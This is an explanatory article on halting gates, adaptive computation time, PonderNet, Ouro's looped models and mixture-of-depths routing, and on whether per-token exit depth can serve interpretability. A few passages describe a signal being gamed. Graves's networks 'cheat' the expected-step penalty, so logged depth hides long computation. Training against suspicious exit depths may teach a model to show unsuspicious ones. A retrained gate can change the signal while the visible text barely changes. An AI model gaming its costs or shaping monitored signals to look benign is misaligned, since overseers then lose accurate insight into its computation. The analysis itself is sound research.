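# Halting decisions and per-token computation as a signal for interpreting neural networks

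## What are halting decisions, and what might they tell an observer?

A halting decision determines, as a neural network runs, how much computation it applies to one piece of its input. Most language models make no such decision and put every token (the unit of text a model reads and predicts, often a word or part of one) through the same fixed sequence of operations, whether it is a comma or the answer to a sum. A minority vary the amount. Some repeat a group of layers until a small learned module signals them to stop, some route tokens around certain layers, and some produce a prediction before the last layer. Each method gives a count of steps for each token. If that count rises wherever the model has a hard problem to solve, researchers who interpret neural networks could use it to locate those problems.

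### The fixed stack

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the text into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector changes on the way, and its value at any given point is the token's hidden state. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, a layer performs two operations, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and adds the result of each to the state that came in:

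$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and the formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Each layer only adds to the state, so the state after any layer equals the original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They have some hope of analyzing a model's components separately, because each component's contribution is a separate term in the sum.

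The MLP works on one token at a time, so information moves between tokens only through attention. For each token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value vector. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the corresponding values. In the text "The capital of Australia is", attention can bring information from "capital" and "Australia" into the state at "is".

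The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software that runs the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again for every new token. In an ordinary transformer, this cache has an entry for every token at every layer. But when tokens stop at different depths, a token that stopped early has no entries at the deeper levels for later tokens to read.

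The output layer compares the final state with every token in the vocabulary and gives each one a probability of coming next. The state at "is" is therefore used to predict the token after "is". This shift is easy to forget when text is coloured by computation, where a dark patch over "is" relates to predicting the word after it.

Two quantities describe such a prediction. The token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat: a probability of one half costs 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.61. Entropy measures how widely the prediction is spread over the possible next tokens $v$:

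$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log p(v)$$

An observer can compute the entropy before the next token appears, but the token loss only afterwards. The two can also differ widely. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9, "Canberra" 0.05 and "Melbourne" 0.05. The entropy is low, about 0.39 nats. If the text continues with "Canberra", the token loss is 3.0 nats, because the model was confident and wrong. A claim that some signal tracks "difficulty" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies entropy or token loss.

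### Reading a state from outside

Two tools for inspecting hidden states recur in work on halting. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the states, such as whether a word is a noun or a statement is false. In the simplest case it is a single linear map, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $g$ converts the raw score into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the property is recoverable from the state, but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the model uses the property. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may ignore it. One way to check is to delete the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's output changes. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the property, since it may hold the same information elsewhere.

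The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state, say after layer 6 of 24, to see what the model would predict there. But the output layer is trained to read states from the last layer, and a state from layer 6 may be organised quite differently. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate correction for each layer. Both methods show only what someone could recover from the state, which may differ from what the model does with it.

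### Three ways to vary the depth

The oldest of the three designs is the looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, which applies the same block of layers several times. Each pass through the block is a loop. After a loop, a halting gate computes the probability of stopping there from the token's state. Adaptive computation time and PonderNet were early versions, and the Ouro language models are the best-known recent one. In Ouro, the token exits once the accumulated probability reaches an exit threshold that the operator sets.

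In a mixture-of-depths model, a learned router in front of a block determines whether a token passes through the block or skips it. Unlike halting, skipping a block does not end the token's computation, because the token may well enter the next one. "Depth" here therefore means the number of blocks the token visited.

In early exit, a token stops partway through an ordinary stack of layers, typically when the prediction at that point looks confident enough. The model then applies its output layer to the intermediate state and emits the result. This is the same operation as the logit lens, except that the output becomes text that a user reads.

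The following table again uses the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The depths are invented, but they show what each design could record.

| State at | Next token | Loops run (of 4) | Blocks visited (of 24) | Exit layer (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | of | 1 | 12 | 6 |
| of | Australia | 2 | 14 | 10 |
| Australia | is | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| is | Canberra | 4 | 24 | 24 |

The word "of" is easy to predict after "capital". After "is", the model has to combine a country with a relation and retrieve a fact. After "of", the next word could be any of nearly two hundred countries, so the entropy is high and the token loss will be high too, but no amount of further computation would reveal which country the writer had in mind. A good gate stops fairly early there. Difficulty matters for halting only when more steps would improve the prediction, and a token may be hard to predict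 even when they would not.

### A number for every token

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Ouro, presents the gate as a way to save computation by using less on easy inputs and more on hard ones. The gate also appeals to people who want to observe the model, because it produces a number for every token as part of normal operation. A probe needs labelled examples and an idea of what to look for, whereas the gate is already part of the model. In Ouro the gate is one linear layer that reads a state of 2,048 numbers, so running it takes very little computation compared with the loops.

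A token's exit depth (the number of loops or layers after which its computation stops) also depends on the threshold the operator sets, however. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) measured the gate of the larger Ouro model at several thresholds. Tokens took an average of 3.55 of the four loops at a threshold of 0.5, and 3.998 at 0.9, where nearly every token had the same exit depth. An observer who logged only exit depths at the higher threshold would learn almost nothing about any individual token. Anyone with access to the model can get a fuller record by storing the probabilities that the gate gives after each loop.

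In Ouro's released code, a token that "stops" early still goes through all four loops. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that each loop has its own level of the KV cache, and that later tokens may need the entries from all four. The exit depth therefore records which loop supplied the prediction, but the amount of computation is the same for every token. To fix this, Mishra and colleagues propose that later tokens read the deepest entry that an exited token left behind.

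Few models are available for studying halting decisions. Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). The smaller has 24 layers and the larger has 48. Both run all their layers up to four times, so a token can pass through up to 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. Mishra and colleagues restrict their study of released models to Ouro because they know of no other competitive public looped model with early exit. The nearest alternative, Nanbeige-4.2-3B, always runs two loops; when they forced it to stop after one, its output degenerated and its scores fell to zero. Huginn, an earlier research model, was trained with a random number of loops between one and 64, and The Decoder's *Huginn* reports that the model can adjust its depth to a task without specific training to do so.

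Much larger looped models exist, but their loop counts are fixed and so carry no information about individual tokens. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026) describes Inkling 2 Mini, a 26.4-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines Lab that sends every token through its middle layers three times. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai is studying adaptive computation, with more loops for harder tasks. For now, nearly all the evidence on trained per-token exits in public language models comes from systems almost 300 times smaller than GLM-5.4, or smaller still.

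### Four tests

A halting signal is useful to an observer only if it tracks difficulty. This is easiest to check on artificial problems, where the experimenter knows how many steps a solution takes. It is harder in ordinary text, where researchers have to rely on token loss or their own sense of which words are easy. There is already some reason to doubt that halting tracks difficulty. When Mishra and colleagues ran Ouro on a range of benchmarks, nearly all tokens exited after the second or third loop, and most exited at the same depth as the token before them. Difficulty in text presumably varies more than that from token to token.

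The signal is also informative only if the model uses the extra steps. Mishra and colleagues trained small looped models from scratch and found that, with one setting of the training penalty, the model did all its processing in the first loop. Later loops passed the state along more or less unchanged, so the loop count would not have shown how much processing the model did. In Ouro, the extra loops do improve predictions, and the gate stops close to the point where they no longer help. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* set the exit threshold very low, at 0.05, and grouped tokens by the loop at which the gate stopped. Among tokens that ran more than one loop, the last loop they ran lowered the token loss by 1.14 to 1.67 nats on average, roughly a three- to fivefold rise in the probability of the correct token. One more loop would have lowered it by less than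 0.05 nats. About 18.5% of tokens stopped after a single loop, and their average loss would have been nearly the same after all four (0.660 nats against 0.667). These loss measurements don't show what kind of processing happens inside a loop.

A halting signal could pass both of these tests and still be redundant if exit depth merely rises and falls with the entropy of the model's predictions, which any language model already provides for each token without a gate. *LoopRPT* (2026), a method for further training looped models, picks out "hard" tokens by the entropy of a teacher model's predictions, even though the looped model has its own gate. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) compares halting rules on Ouro. Each rule is applied the same way: it computes a score after loops one, two and three, and the token exits when the score passes a threshold. The candidates include Ouro's own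 gate, a probe whose inputs include entropy, and a baseline that uses the same depth for every token. The baseline matters because a gate that cannot beat it has not been shown to carry information about individual tokens.

Finally, the signal must remain reliable when the model is used on new kinds of text, trained further or given a different exit threshold, and when someone optimises the model for something that affects the signal. A developer who wants to save computation will lower exit depths overall, and training that penalises suspicious-looking depths may teach the model to produce unsuspicious ones. In the last stage of Ouro's training, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate, which changed the halting probabilities but not the prediction available after each loop. Anyone who can retrain the gate can do the same, and at a high exit threshold, where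 almost every token runs to the last loop anyway, the text that users see would barely differ.

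## How does a network learn when to stop computing?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A step count is hard to train this way because it is a whole number. A small change to the halting gate usually leaves the count unchanged, but occasionally makes it jump, for example from three to two. Methods for learned halting therefore replace the count during training with a quantity that changes smoothly, and they differ mainly in which quantity they use.

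### Adaptive computation time

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state from each item to the next, ordinarily updating that state once per item. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes adaptive computation time (ACT), under which the network can update its state several times before moving on, using the same weights each time. An extra input flag marks the first update for each item, so the input for a second update on one item differs from the input for a first update on an identical item.

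After update $n$ the network has a state $s_n$ and a provisional output $y_n$. A halting unit, the forerunner of the halting gate, reads the state and computes a number between 0 and 1:

$$h_n = \sigma(W_h s_n + b_h)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into that range. The network keeps updating until these halting values add up to almost one:

$$N = \min\Big\{n' : \sum_{n=1}^{n'} h_n \ge 1-\epsilon\Big\}$$

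Graves set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. Since $\sigma$ never quite reaches 1, every item would need at least two updates without it.

The halting values then serve as weights. Each update before the last has its own halting value as its weight, and the last has the remainder $R$, whatever is still missing from one:

$$R = 1-\sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n, \qquad p_n = \begin{cases} h_n & n < N\\ R & n = N\end{cases}$$

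The state that the network carries to the next item, and the output it emits, are weighted averages over all the updates:

$$s = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n s_n, \qquad y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n y_n$$

This averaging makes the method trainable, because a small change in a halting value produces a small change in the output. Graves considered drawing a stopping point at random instead, but rejected it because the noise would build up over a long sequence, where each halting decision affects all the later ones. Averaging assumes that a blend of two states means something in between the two. Graves expected this assumption to matter less as training converges, since the weight then tends to concentrate on one update. Until it does, a probe on the outgoing state reads a mixture that did not exist at any single step.

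Nothing so far discourages long computation, and Graves writes that an unconstrained network will tend to use as many steps as it can. He therefore adds a ponder cost of $N + R$ for each item, weighted by a time penalty $\tau$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau \sum_t \big(N_t + R_t\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the items of the sequence. If the loss is in nats and $\tau$ is 0.01, an additional update has to lower the loss by about 0.01 nats to be worth its price.

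$N$ is still a whole number, so Graves treats it as a constant and lets the gradient act on $R$ alone. For every update before the last, this gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat{\mathcal{L}}}{\partial h_n} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\,(y_n - y_N) + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s}\,(s_n - s_N) - \tau$$

Raising $h_n$ moves weight from the last update to update $n$. The first two terms measure how this shift changes the loss, and $\tau$ is the reward for making it. Training therefore raises an early halting value unless the last state is better than the early one by more than $\tau$. As the early values grow, the running total reaches 0.99 sooner, and at some point $N$ drops by one.

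Graves's networks processed their input one item at a time. In 2018 Dehghani and colleagues applied ACT to a transformer, which processes all positions in a text in parallel, and gave each position its own halting count. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) traces the design of most later looped models to this model, the Universal Transformer.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit and changed the meaning of its output. In PonderNet the value $\lambda_n$ is a conditional probability, the chance of stopping at step $n$ given that the network has not stopped earlier. The chance of stopping at exactly step $n$ is then the chance of passing every earlier step multiplied by $\lambda_n$:

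$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1} (1-\lambda_j)$$

Together these numbers form the exit distribution. If the number of steps is capped, the last step can take all the remaining probability.

At each step $n$, a trained PonderNet randomly halts with probability $\lambda_n$ or continues. It returns the prediction from the step where it halts, without blending states or outputs across steps. Two runs on the same question can therefore halt at different steps, so the halting step recorded from one run depends partly on the question and partly on chance. These random draws don't affect the exit distribution, which gives the probability of halting at each step.

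During training, the network runs through many steps and averages their losses instead of their outputs:

$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n\, \mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}_n) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, p_G\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $\hat{y}_n$ is the prediction at step $n$. Every step with some probability of halting must produce a usable prediction on its own, which ACT does not require.

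The second term pulls the exit distribution towards a depth prior $p_G$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they move apart, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull. The prior is geometric, $p_G(n) = \lambda_p(1-\lambda_p)^{n-1}$, with the same chance $\lambda_p$ of stopping at every step and an average length of $1/\lambda_p$ steps. The prior draws the average depth towards that length and keeps some probability on every depth, so the later steps continue to be trained.

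Banino and colleagues do not penalise computation directly, and they argue that minimising the number of steps is a poor goal in itself. They also object that ACT's penalty on computation acts on the halting values only through the remainder, which biases the gradient. Since attention can process a whole input at once, they suggest replacing per-item halting with a single decision for the whole input. The network then has one depth for each question, so depth no longer varies between tokens.

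### One set of gate values, several depths

Ouro returned to separate decisions for each token. Zhu and colleagues turn its gate's stopping probabilities $\lambda_t$ into an exit distribution with PonderNet's formula. The fourth and last loop takes the remaining probability, so only the first three gate values matter. Instead of drawing at random as PonderNet does, Ouro compares the accumulated probability with its exit threshold $q$:

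$$t_{\mathrm{exit}} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{t=1}^{m} p_t \ge q\Big\}$$

Suppose a gate produces the values 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 after the first three steps, with a cap of four steps. Under ACT, the running total is 0.3, then 0.8, then 1.2, so it passes 0.99 at step 3 and the network stops there. The remainder is $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, the ponder cost is 3.2, and the network averages the three states with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

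The PonderNet reading of the same values gives:

- $p_1 = 0.30$
- $p_2 = 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$
- $p_3 = 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.14$
- $p_4 = 0.21$, the probability left over

The expected depth is $0.30 + 2(0.35) + 3(0.14) + 4(0.21) = 2.26$. The accumulated probabilities are 0.30, 0.65, 0.79 and 1, so the exit step depends on the threshold the operator sets.

| Rule | Depth |
|---|---|
| ACT, number of updates | 3 |
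| ACT, average step weighted by its share in the output | 1.9 |
| PonderNet, expected depth | 2.26 |
| PonderNet, random draw | 1, 2, 3 or 4 (30%, 35%, 14%, 21%) |
| Ouro's rule, threshold 0.5 | 2 |
| Ouro's rule, threshold 0.7 | 3 |
| Ouro's rule, threshold 0.8 | 4 |

A reported depth thus depends on the stopping rule as well as on the network, and is hard to interpret without knowing the rule. Changing the threshold can even change which of two tokens exits first. Suppose a second token has gate values of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.1, which give accumulated probabilities of 0.45, 0.505, 0.55 and 1. At a threshold of 0.4, it exits after one loop and the first token after two. At 0.6, the first token still exits after two loops, but the second runs all four. A single exit depth cannot show that the second token's probability is split mainly between stopping after one loop and running all four.

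ACT's count also has the weakness of treating every update equally, however little it contributes to the output. If the first halting value is 0.98, the network makes a second update that contributes two percent of the output, but the logged depth is two.

### What the Ouro gate learns from

Ouro's gate goes through two stages of training. In the first it learns together with the language model. For each token, Zhu and colleagues minimise

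$$\sum_{t=1}^{4} p_t\, \ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the token loss after loop $t$ and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the exit distribution. This entropy measures how widely the gate spreads its probability over the four loops, and is separate from the entropy of the model's prediction.

The term is equivalent to PonderNet's penalty for diverging from a prior, with a uniform prior that gives each of the four loops a quarter of the probability. The divergence from this prior is $\log 4 - H(p)$, and the constant $\log 4$ doesn't affect training. Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform prior because a geometric one favours early exits regardless of the input. The uniform prior also gave the lower training loss in a comparison on a model with 776 million parameters.

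A short calculation makes clearer what this objective rewards. If the losses $\ell_t$ were fixed, the exit distribution that minimises it would be

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-\ell_t/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{-\ell_k/\beta}}$$

The gate has to rely on predicted losses because the next token is still unknown. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the value used for most of Ouro's training, a loop should receive 2.7 times the probability of another if its loss is 0.05 nats lower, and 55 times if its loss is 0.2 nats lower.

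Only the differences in loss between loops matter in this formula. A token with a loss of 5 nats after every loop is very hard to predict, and one with a loss of 0.01 nats after every loop is trivial, but the best exit distribution for both puts a quarter of the probability on each loop. At a threshold of 0.5, both tokens exit after two loops. A gate trained this way can at best learn how much additional loops help.

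Marchenko and colleagues trained a model of Ouro's design with eight loops and a $\beta$ of 0.1, and found that loops five to eight changed the loss by about 0.01 nats or less. The formula predicts that loops whose losses differ by 0.01 nats should receive nearly equal probability, within a factor of about 1.1, and the gate did spread its probability evenly over loops four to eight. Judged by its exit depths, this model would appear to compute deeply on many tokens, even though almost all of the improvement came from the first three or four loops.

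The second stage, in which only the gate learns, gives it a more direct target. Zhu and colleagues measure how much loop $t$ lowered the token loss compared with the loop before, $I_t = \max(0,\, \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t)$, and convert this into a label for the probability of continuing:

$$w_t = \sigma\big(50\,(I_t - 0.005)\big)$$

The gate then learns to match $1-\lambda_t$ to the label $w_t$. The label is 0.99 for an improvement of 0.1 nats, 0.90 for 0.05 nats, and 0.44 when a loop brings no improvement.

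Because improvements are never negative, the label never falls below 0.44, so a gate that matched its labels perfectly would never give a stopping probability above 0.56. If the first three loops all reached that maximum, the accumulated probability would be 0.56, then 0.81, then 0.92. A threshold above 0.92 would therefore send every token through to the fourth loop, and a threshold of 0.9 would let very few exit earlier. This agrees with the nearly uniform exit depths of the larger Ouro model at 0.9.

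The label is also based on the loop that has just finished, so under the formula as written, the gate should stop after a useless loop. But at a very low threshold, the released gate usually stops after a useful loop and just before a useless one. Perhaps the code aligns the labels differently from the formula, or perhaps the first stage of training influenced the released gate more than the second did.

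The second stage improves the gate's decisions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Zhu and colleagues report about 66% accuracy at an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 64% for the gate from the first stage alone.

### How training goes wrong

ACT's weak point is $\tau$, which sets the trade-off between errors and computing steps. Graves writes that the network's behaviour is quite sensitive to $\tau$ and that there is no obvious way to choose it, unless errors and computation have known values in a common unit such as money. He searched by brute force, training 20 networks for each of many values of $\tau$. At low values, networks that had learned to solve the same artificial task differed widely in how many steps they took, so the problem alone does not determine the step count, even among networks that solve it.

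Banino and colleagues repeated the task and found that ACT solved it for only a few values of $\tau$, with large differences between random starting points. PonderNet failed only when the prior was so steep that it averaged about one step. With a prior average of ten steps, PonderNet settled at roughly three. The prior is easier to interpret than $\tau$ because the inverse of its parameter is the average number of steps.

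A second failure explains why Graves penalized $N + R$ instead of the expected number of steps, which seems more natural. In a footnote, he describes trying the expected number. He treated the halting values as conditional probabilities, as PonderNet later did, but still averaged the states. The networks learned to "cheat", in his word, by setting the first halting value just below the limit, keeping the next ones at zero, and stopping only much later.

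In an invented example, the first halting value is 0.98, the next eight are zero, and the tenth is 1. The expected cost is $0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$ steps, although the network has computed ten. The tenth state has a weight of only 0.02 in the average, against 0.98 for the first, but the network can make the tenth dominate by making its numbers well over 49 times as large as those in the first. Graves's own cost for the same sequence is 10.02.

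PonderNet also trains on expected quantities, but it averages losses, so enlarging a state would not raise the two-percent weight of the tenth prediction, and this trick would gain nothing. The trick still matters when choosing what to log. An observer who logged the expected depth of Graves's networks would have recorded a little over one step, although the networks computed for far longer. The pressure to save steps was enough to produce this mismatch, without anyone training the networks to hide anything.

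The third failure is collapse, in which the gate puts nearly all its probability on one depth for every token. Both PonderNet and Ouro weight each step's loss by its exit probability, so a step with little probability receives little training. Its predictions then stay poor, and the gate keeps giving it little probability. This feedback can favour either early or late steps. Zhu and colleagues describe it favouring the last loop, because deeper loops usually predict better. The gate therefore gives them more probability, they receive more of the training, and their advantage grows. The entropy term is meant to prevent this.

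Marchenko and colleagues observed the opposite early in the training of a four-loop model. The gate learned to exit after the first loop, the later loops stopped receiving gradient, and the model continued training as an ordinary transformer. They varied the strength $\beta$ of the entropy term and the learning-rate warmup, an initial period in which parameter updates gradually become larger.

| Strength $\beta$ | Warmup | Probability of exit after the first loop |
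|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no | near 1 until the run ended at step 2,267 |
| 0.15 | no | near 1, then recovery within about 1,000 steps |
| 0.05 | yes | near 0.9 for about 500 steps, then recovery by about step 1,500 |
| 0.15 | yes | no collapse |

The size of the entropy term suggests why the stronger setting helped. Moving from an even spread to a single loop adds $\beta \log 4$ to the loss, which is 0.07 nats at a strength of 0.05 and 0.21 at 0.15. Both are small compared with the losses of several nats typical at the start of training, so a slight early advantage for the first loop could outweigh the weaker penalty. But Marchenko and colleagues trained each configuration only once, and the exact step numbers could well differ in another run.

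The collapsed run's language-modelling loss looked the same as that of the healthy runs, even though its gate had stopped distinguishing between tokens. Marchenko and colleagues conclude that developers have to monitor the exit distribution directly. In a later, larger run with the stronger setting, the average exit probabilities settled at 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.30 and moved by less than 0.01 over a further 200 billion tokens. The gate had therefore not collapsed onto one loop, but these averages cannot show whether it treated different tokens differently.

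Collapse can also affect a middle loop. When Marchenko and colleagues converted an ordinary pretrained model into one with three loops, the gate in one version stopped selecting the second. The loss at that loop rose to about 10 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000 for the correct token. To keep every loop trained, they added a small, equal share of each loop's loss to the training objective, regardless of how often the gate selected it. During reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its answers, the larger model's gate collapsed onto earlier loops when the reward signal also reached the exit probabilities. A halting signal that carried information after pretraining may therefore lose it in later training.

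### Training on whether more depth helps

A more direct approach is to measure at which depth each example does best and train the gate to predict that. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RecurTrace*, did this with existing Qwen3 models. They froze the original weights, looped three of the middle layers, and added a module that lets each looped layer read its own states from earlier loops. Their halting head is a single linear layer that predicts whether to continue. Its label after loop $t$ is

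$$y_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \min_{t'>t} \mathcal{L}_{t'} < \mathcal{L}_t - 0.01\\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on the correct answer after $t$ loops and $t'$ runs up to 16. This differs from Ouro's second stage in one important way. Imagine losses of 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 after four loops. Ouro's label after the third loop leans towards stopping, because that loop brought nothing. The label in RecurTrace is to continue, because the fourth loop still lies ahead.

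On 2,400 math word problems from the MathQA benchmark, the 1.7-billion-parameter version answered 56.9% correctly with an average of 2.04 loops. The best fixed depth, two loops for every problem, gave 54.7%. Wang and colleagues also trained the same head with the ACT and PonderNet objectives. With either objective, the model stopped after one loop on every problem, at each of three penalty strengths, and scored 50.0%.

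That comparison is weak evidence against ACT or PonderNet in general, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the collapse to adding a penalised gate to a frozen model, where the gate cannot shape the network to make later loops useful. Part of their explanation is that both penalties reward stopping early, but this fits ACT better than PonderNet. The geometric prior they used for PonderNet has a mean of five steps, so it should pull the gate away from a depth of one.

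Another cause seems at least as likely. Both baselines minimised the distance between the chosen depth and the best depth for each example, instead of the real loss. If one loop is best for most problems and the head cannot reliably identify the exceptions, always choosing one loop minimises that distance even without any penalty.

RecurTrace's own head comes close to the same behaviour. It mostly stops after one loop unless a rule imposes a minimum of two, and with that rule 97.3% of the problems stop at the minimum. The whole gain over the fixed depth comes from about 65 problems that went further, of which 56 changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. When the head continued past two loops, the extra loops lowered the loss by more than the margin in about 85% of cases. But it continued on only 55 of the roughly 153 problems on which further depth would have lowered the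 loss.

The same experiment measured how often more depth helps with hard problems. The model got 1,087 problems wrong with two loops, and only 151 of those (14%) were answered correctly at any depth up to 16. One of the rival heads was instead trained to continue whenever the current answer is wrong. It scored 55.7%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to its inability to separate problems that more depth can solve from problems that are simply hard.

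Lowering the threshold for continuing makes the loop count look more like a measure of difficulty. With no two-loop minimum and an average of 2.80 loops, problems that the model got wrong after one loop received 3.10 loops and the others 2.50. At the main setting the gap was only 0.06 loops. But accuracy at the lower threshold fell to 53.6%, below the accuracy at fixed depth, so a developer would have no reason to use the setting where the loop count best tracks difficulty.

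RecurTrace also does not give a per-token signal. The head reads an average over the whole prompt once, and the model then uses the chosen depth for every token of its answer. When Wang and colleagues extended the method to five other benchmarks, they trained a separate head and chose a separate threshold for each, so a count of two loops on one benchmark comes from a different gate than the same count on another.

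## How do routing and early exit decide which tokens get more layers?

A learned halting gate scores each token separately, so all or none of the tokens in a text could stop early. The amount of computation therefore varies from one text to the next, which is awkward for hardware that works fastest on operations of a predictable size. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) sets the total computation in advance and trains the network to divide it among the tokens.

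### Competing for a place

A block here is one attention operation and the MLP that follows it. In front of each routed block, a router multiplies a token's state $x_i$ by a learned vector to produce a score, $r_i = w^\top x_i$. The developer sets the block's capacity $C$, the number of tokens it will process from each sequence. The $C$ tokens with the highest scores pass through the block, and the others go around it unchanged:

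$$x_i' = \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde{X}) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the } C \text{ highest scores}\\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{X}$ is the set of selected tokens and $f_i(\tilde{X})$ is the block's output for token $i$. The score both ranks the token and scales the block's output. Selection is all-or-nothing, so it provides no useful gradient. The scaling makes the router trainable because gradient descent can raise a selected token's score when a larger contribution from the block would lower the loss.

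In Raposo and colleagues' best configuration, every other block was routed, with a capacity of 12.5%, or 256 of 2,048 tokens. The blocks in between processed every token. As a control, they replaced the learned scores with random ones, and the model did far worse than an ordinary transformer. The learned scores therefore identify tokens for which the block matters.

Routing scores don't show why a token matters. A token that skips a block leaves no keys or values there, so later tokens cannot attend to it at that block. Raposo and colleagues point out that routing therefore affects later predictions as well as the current one. A character's name might get a high score because the word after it is hard to predict, or because predictions over the next two pages depend on it.

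In an invented example of the ranking, a text has eight tokens and the model's first routed block has a capacity of two.

| Token | Score | Score when "Perth" replaces "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| The | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| capital | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| of | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Australia | **0.4** | 0.4 |
| is | **2.1** | **2.1** |
| not | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Sydney / Perth | −0.3 | **0.6** |
| . | −1.5 | −1.6 |

The two tokens in bold pass through the block. Attention uses only earlier text, so changing the city doesn't change the state or the score at "Australia". But "Perth" scores 0.6, which pushes "Australia" out of the top two. The router selects tokens by their rank within one sequence, and a token's rank can fall even when the token and the text before it stay the same.

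The swap also affects "is", even though "is" keeps its place. In the first version, "is" can attend to "Australia" and itself, but in the second it can attend only to itself. A word two places later has therefore changed the state that predicts "not".

Ranking also makes a routed block process its full capacity of tokens in every sequence. A block with a capacity of 256 processes 256 tokens whether the sequence is a difficult proof or a recited multiplication table, so the number of tokens it processes doesn't indicate how hard the text is.

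### Routing without the later tokens

When a model generates text, the router cannot rank a token against later tokens because they don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues tested two replacements for this ranking. The first is an extra training loss that pushes the scores of selected tokens above zero and the scores of the rest below it, so that during generation a token enters the block if its score is positive. This loss made language modelling about 0.2 to 0.3% worse. The second is a small separate network, the predictor, which receives the same state as the router and learns to predict whether the token would be in the top $C$. Training the predictor does not affect the rest of the model.

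Under the positive-score rule, "Australia" enters the block in both versions of the example, and three tokens enter it in the second. The capacity is no longer a hard limit, and whether a token enters depends only on its own state.

Early in training, these substitutes already matched the true selection for 97 to 99% of tokens. Those figures are high partly because a rule that sent every token around the block would be right 87.5% of the time. Even at 99%, the errors could affect up to 8% of the selected tokens. Still, a token's own state nearly always determines whether it is selected, and competition like that in the example matters mainly for tokens near the cutoff. But the substitutes still learn a relative standard, namely whether a token with a given state usually ranks in the top eighth of a training sequence.

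How routing decisions were collected matters when interpreting them, because running a finished text through the model with top-$C$ selection can give different decisions from those made when the model generated it.

### Ranking tokens loop by loop

*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applied routing to looped transformers and compared two schemes, whose names come from models that route tokens to specialised subnetworks called experts. In the expert-choice scheme, a router ranks the tokens before each loop and sends a fixed share of them on, and a token that drops out cannot return. In the token-choice scheme, a router reads each token once, before the first loop, and permanently assigns it a number of loops.

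With three loops, the expert-choice router sent all tokens through the first loop, two thirds through the second and one third through the third. Exactly a third of the tokens therefore stop after each loop, and the average depth is two loops for any text. A token-choice router doesn't fix these shares and tends to send too many tokens to the same depth, so Bae and colleagues added a penalty that pushes it towards an even split.

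Expert-choice routing leaks information from later tokens, as mixture-of-depths does. Token-choice routing avoids this leak but performed worse. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for models with three loops and 118 million parameters.

| Model | Training compute (10¹⁸ operations) | Training text (billion tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three loops for every token | 16.5 | 20 | 41.5% |
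| Token-choice | 16.5 | 30 | 40.0% |
| Expert-choice | 16.5 | 30 | 42.6% |
| Expert-choice | 11.0 | 20 | 41.8% |

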